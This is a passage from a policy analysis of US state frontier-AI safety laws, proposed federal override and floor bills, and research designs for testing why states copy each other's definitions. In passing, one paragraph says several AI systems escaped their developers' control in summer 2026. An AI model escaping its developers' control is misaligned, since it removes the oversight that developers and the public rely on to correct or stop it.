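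| Stronger state laws | stay in force | stay in force | stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a sponsor from each party. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause others. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards.

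None of the three is law, and an override could return. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill between the November election and January, when the new Congress meets.

The history only partly fits the explanation that states feared federal override. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's in the months after the December order, as the explanation predicts. But Illinois added its audits in the summer, while the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were still proposing to override state laws on catastrophic risk. Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were "imminent", although the bill still had the override clause. States that wanted to look uniform would have waited. Fear of override may have led states to legislate sooner, but done little to keep their laws alike.

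If Congress passes a floor, researchers will learn little from a state loosening its law, because developers would have to meet the federal minimum anyway. But they could gain another kind of evidence if state agencies used the recognition clauses to accept a strict federal reporting rule in place of their own. Developers could then follow a single rule even if the states' rules differed. If the states' reporting rules drifted apart soon afterwards, the savings companies got from uniform rules had probably kept them similar. If the rules stayed the same for years, researchers would learn less, because nobody would have had much reason to change them.

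### Tests already on the calendar

California's Department of Technology must advise on updating the definitions by 1 January 2027. Without waiting for that advice, legislators introduced a package on 7 December 2026 that would pause work on self-improving AI for a time, strengthen human oversight and require plans for shutting down unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The shutdown plans revive an idea that had disappeared from state bills after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, describes another proposal, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

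Some parts of these proposals would test matching better than others. Researchers would learn little about it from a duty to admit auditors, like Illinois's audit requirement. They would learn more from a change in which companies the law covers, because that would affect the shared definitions, but how much more would depend on how California made the change. If it only lowered the revenue threshold, the largest developers would notice no difference, and the smaller ones would face one new law. If it replaced computing power with another measure, developers would have to sort their models in two ways until New York and Illinois followed.

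Researchers should decide in advance how long to wait before judging the results. New York's agency doesn't have to report on its law until 2028, and Illinois's doesn't have to until 2029, so 2027 would be too early to conclude that the others had failed to follow. The end of 2029 would be fairer.

The timing of the package fits more than one explanation of why California is moving now. The threat of an override had receded by December, which fits the explanation that fear of one had held lawmakers back. But several AI systems had escaped their developers' control during the summer, and voters had just given Democrats control of Congress. Either development could also have encouraged California's lawmakers.

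Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, so other states can't learn from their results until about 2029. California lawmakers were already promoting bills on standards for independent assessments in June 2026 (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*). A state that copies the audit duty before 2028 may have good arguments for it, but it can't be acting on evidence from Illinois's audits.

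Federal pressure will complicate the comparison. Hashim and colleagues note that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If several states require audits in 2027, they may be following Illinois, or they may be writing into law what the White House has already demanded. The wording of their laws could help distinguish the two, because Illinois's rules on auditors' independence and on publishing a summary within 30 days are specific enough for a copy to be recognizable.

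The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. If it imposed a large fine for, say, ignoring manipulation risks, and companies then added safeguards worldwide rather than only in Europe, that would be evidence of a Brussels effect on conduct. American states might then add manipulation to their own lists of risks. That would be evidence of trading up only if companies had asked them to, because otherwise the states might have learned from the case.

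The Commission could also raise or replace its threshold of 10^25 operations, since the Code's drafters expected that threshold to go out of date. California's department must consider international standards when it recommends definitions. If the department cited a new European threshold and the legislature adopted it, there would be a rare written record of the reasons.

### The small number of adopters

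Three states and the EU provide few observations, and the three states aren't independent of one another because they share a governing party and heard from the same companies.

With only three adopters, it could take years to tell whether anything is holding the shared definition in place. Suppose nothing is, and each state has a 20 percent chance of changing the definition in any year. All three would leave it unchanged for a whole year about half the time, and for three years in a row about 13 percent of the time. The chance would fall below 5 percent, a common threshold for rejecting a null hypothesis, only after five years without a change. With twelve adopters, the chance of a single year without a change would be about 7 percent.

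Researchers would have more cases if they also counted failed bills and withdrawn amendments that would have changed a shared definition, and bills in states such as Michigan and Massachusetts. Counting individual clauses would add still more, but a legislature usually votes on them together, so fifty clauses in one law are not fifty separate decisions.

State laws on chatbots could serve as a comparison. Republican and Democratic states have restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children, according to ABC News. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour for one state more cheaply than it can comply with several definitions of a frontier model. If the chatbot laws diverge over ten years while the frontier definitions stay the same, the higher cost of differing frontier definitions is a likely reason. The comparison would be rough, because child safety has its own politics.

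### Four research designs

Two people who haven't seen which clauses states copied could rate how much it would cost a developer if each clause differed between states. Others would then check how closely the clauses match. Suppose the laws contain 40 clauses, half of them costly to vary. If 18 of the 20 costly clauses match but only 9 of the other 20 do, lawmakers probably copied to save companies money. If 17 in each group match, they probably worked from a template. This comparison could largely settle how the text spread, but it couldn't show why the text persists until states had begun to amend it, so somebody would have to repeat it every year.

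Dated drafts, committee analyses and lobbyists' letters can show where an idea first appeared and who asked for it. For example, in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that new provisions in California's SB 53 drew on the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Newsom had convened. That ties the transparency duties to advisers rather than to companies asking for a uniform rule.

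Official records could also show whether anyone in New York or Illinois tried to change a shared definition and gave up because California had the old one, which is the most important missing evidence. A committee memo giving that reason would be direct evidence of a coordination problem, while a memo about a company's threat to leave the state would point to competition. But the reasons in these records are the official ones, which may not be the real ones, and the important conversations may not have been recorded.

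**Interviews.** A researcher can ask a legislator whether they would vote for an improvement to the law if New York kept the old text, and whether they would if New York were certain to change too. A legislator who answers no to the first question and yes to the second is held back only by coordination, like the two regulators in the earlier example. One who answers no to both objects to the change itself.

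People may describe their motives too favorably. A survey experiment would reduce that problem by showing each legislator only one of two versions of the question, chosen at random. The three states have 510 state legislators, so having only three states matters less here. If a fifth of the legislators answered, about 50 would read each version, enough to detect a difference of 20 to 30 percentage points but not one of 5.

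To judge whether the savings from matching laws are large enough to matter, researchers need to know what a developer spends to comply with a second law that matches the first, and what it spends if the definitions differ. Interviews can't show this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, so there are few companies to ask for figures. Those companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because high costs strengthen the case for a federal override.

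From 2028, auditors' prices will provide a partial check on whether harmonized rules persist because they save companies money. If an auditor charged $2 million to check Illinois's requirements and $2.1 million to check a matching California law as well, the second law would add little to the price. If checking two conflicting laws cost $3 million, matching laws would save the developer $900,000 a year. That might well persuade a company to write to a legislative committee, but it is unlikely to make one leave a state. If the savings turn out to be trivial, researchers can rule them out as the main reason for persistence. If they are large, researchers would still need drafting records or interviews to show that lawmakers took them into account.
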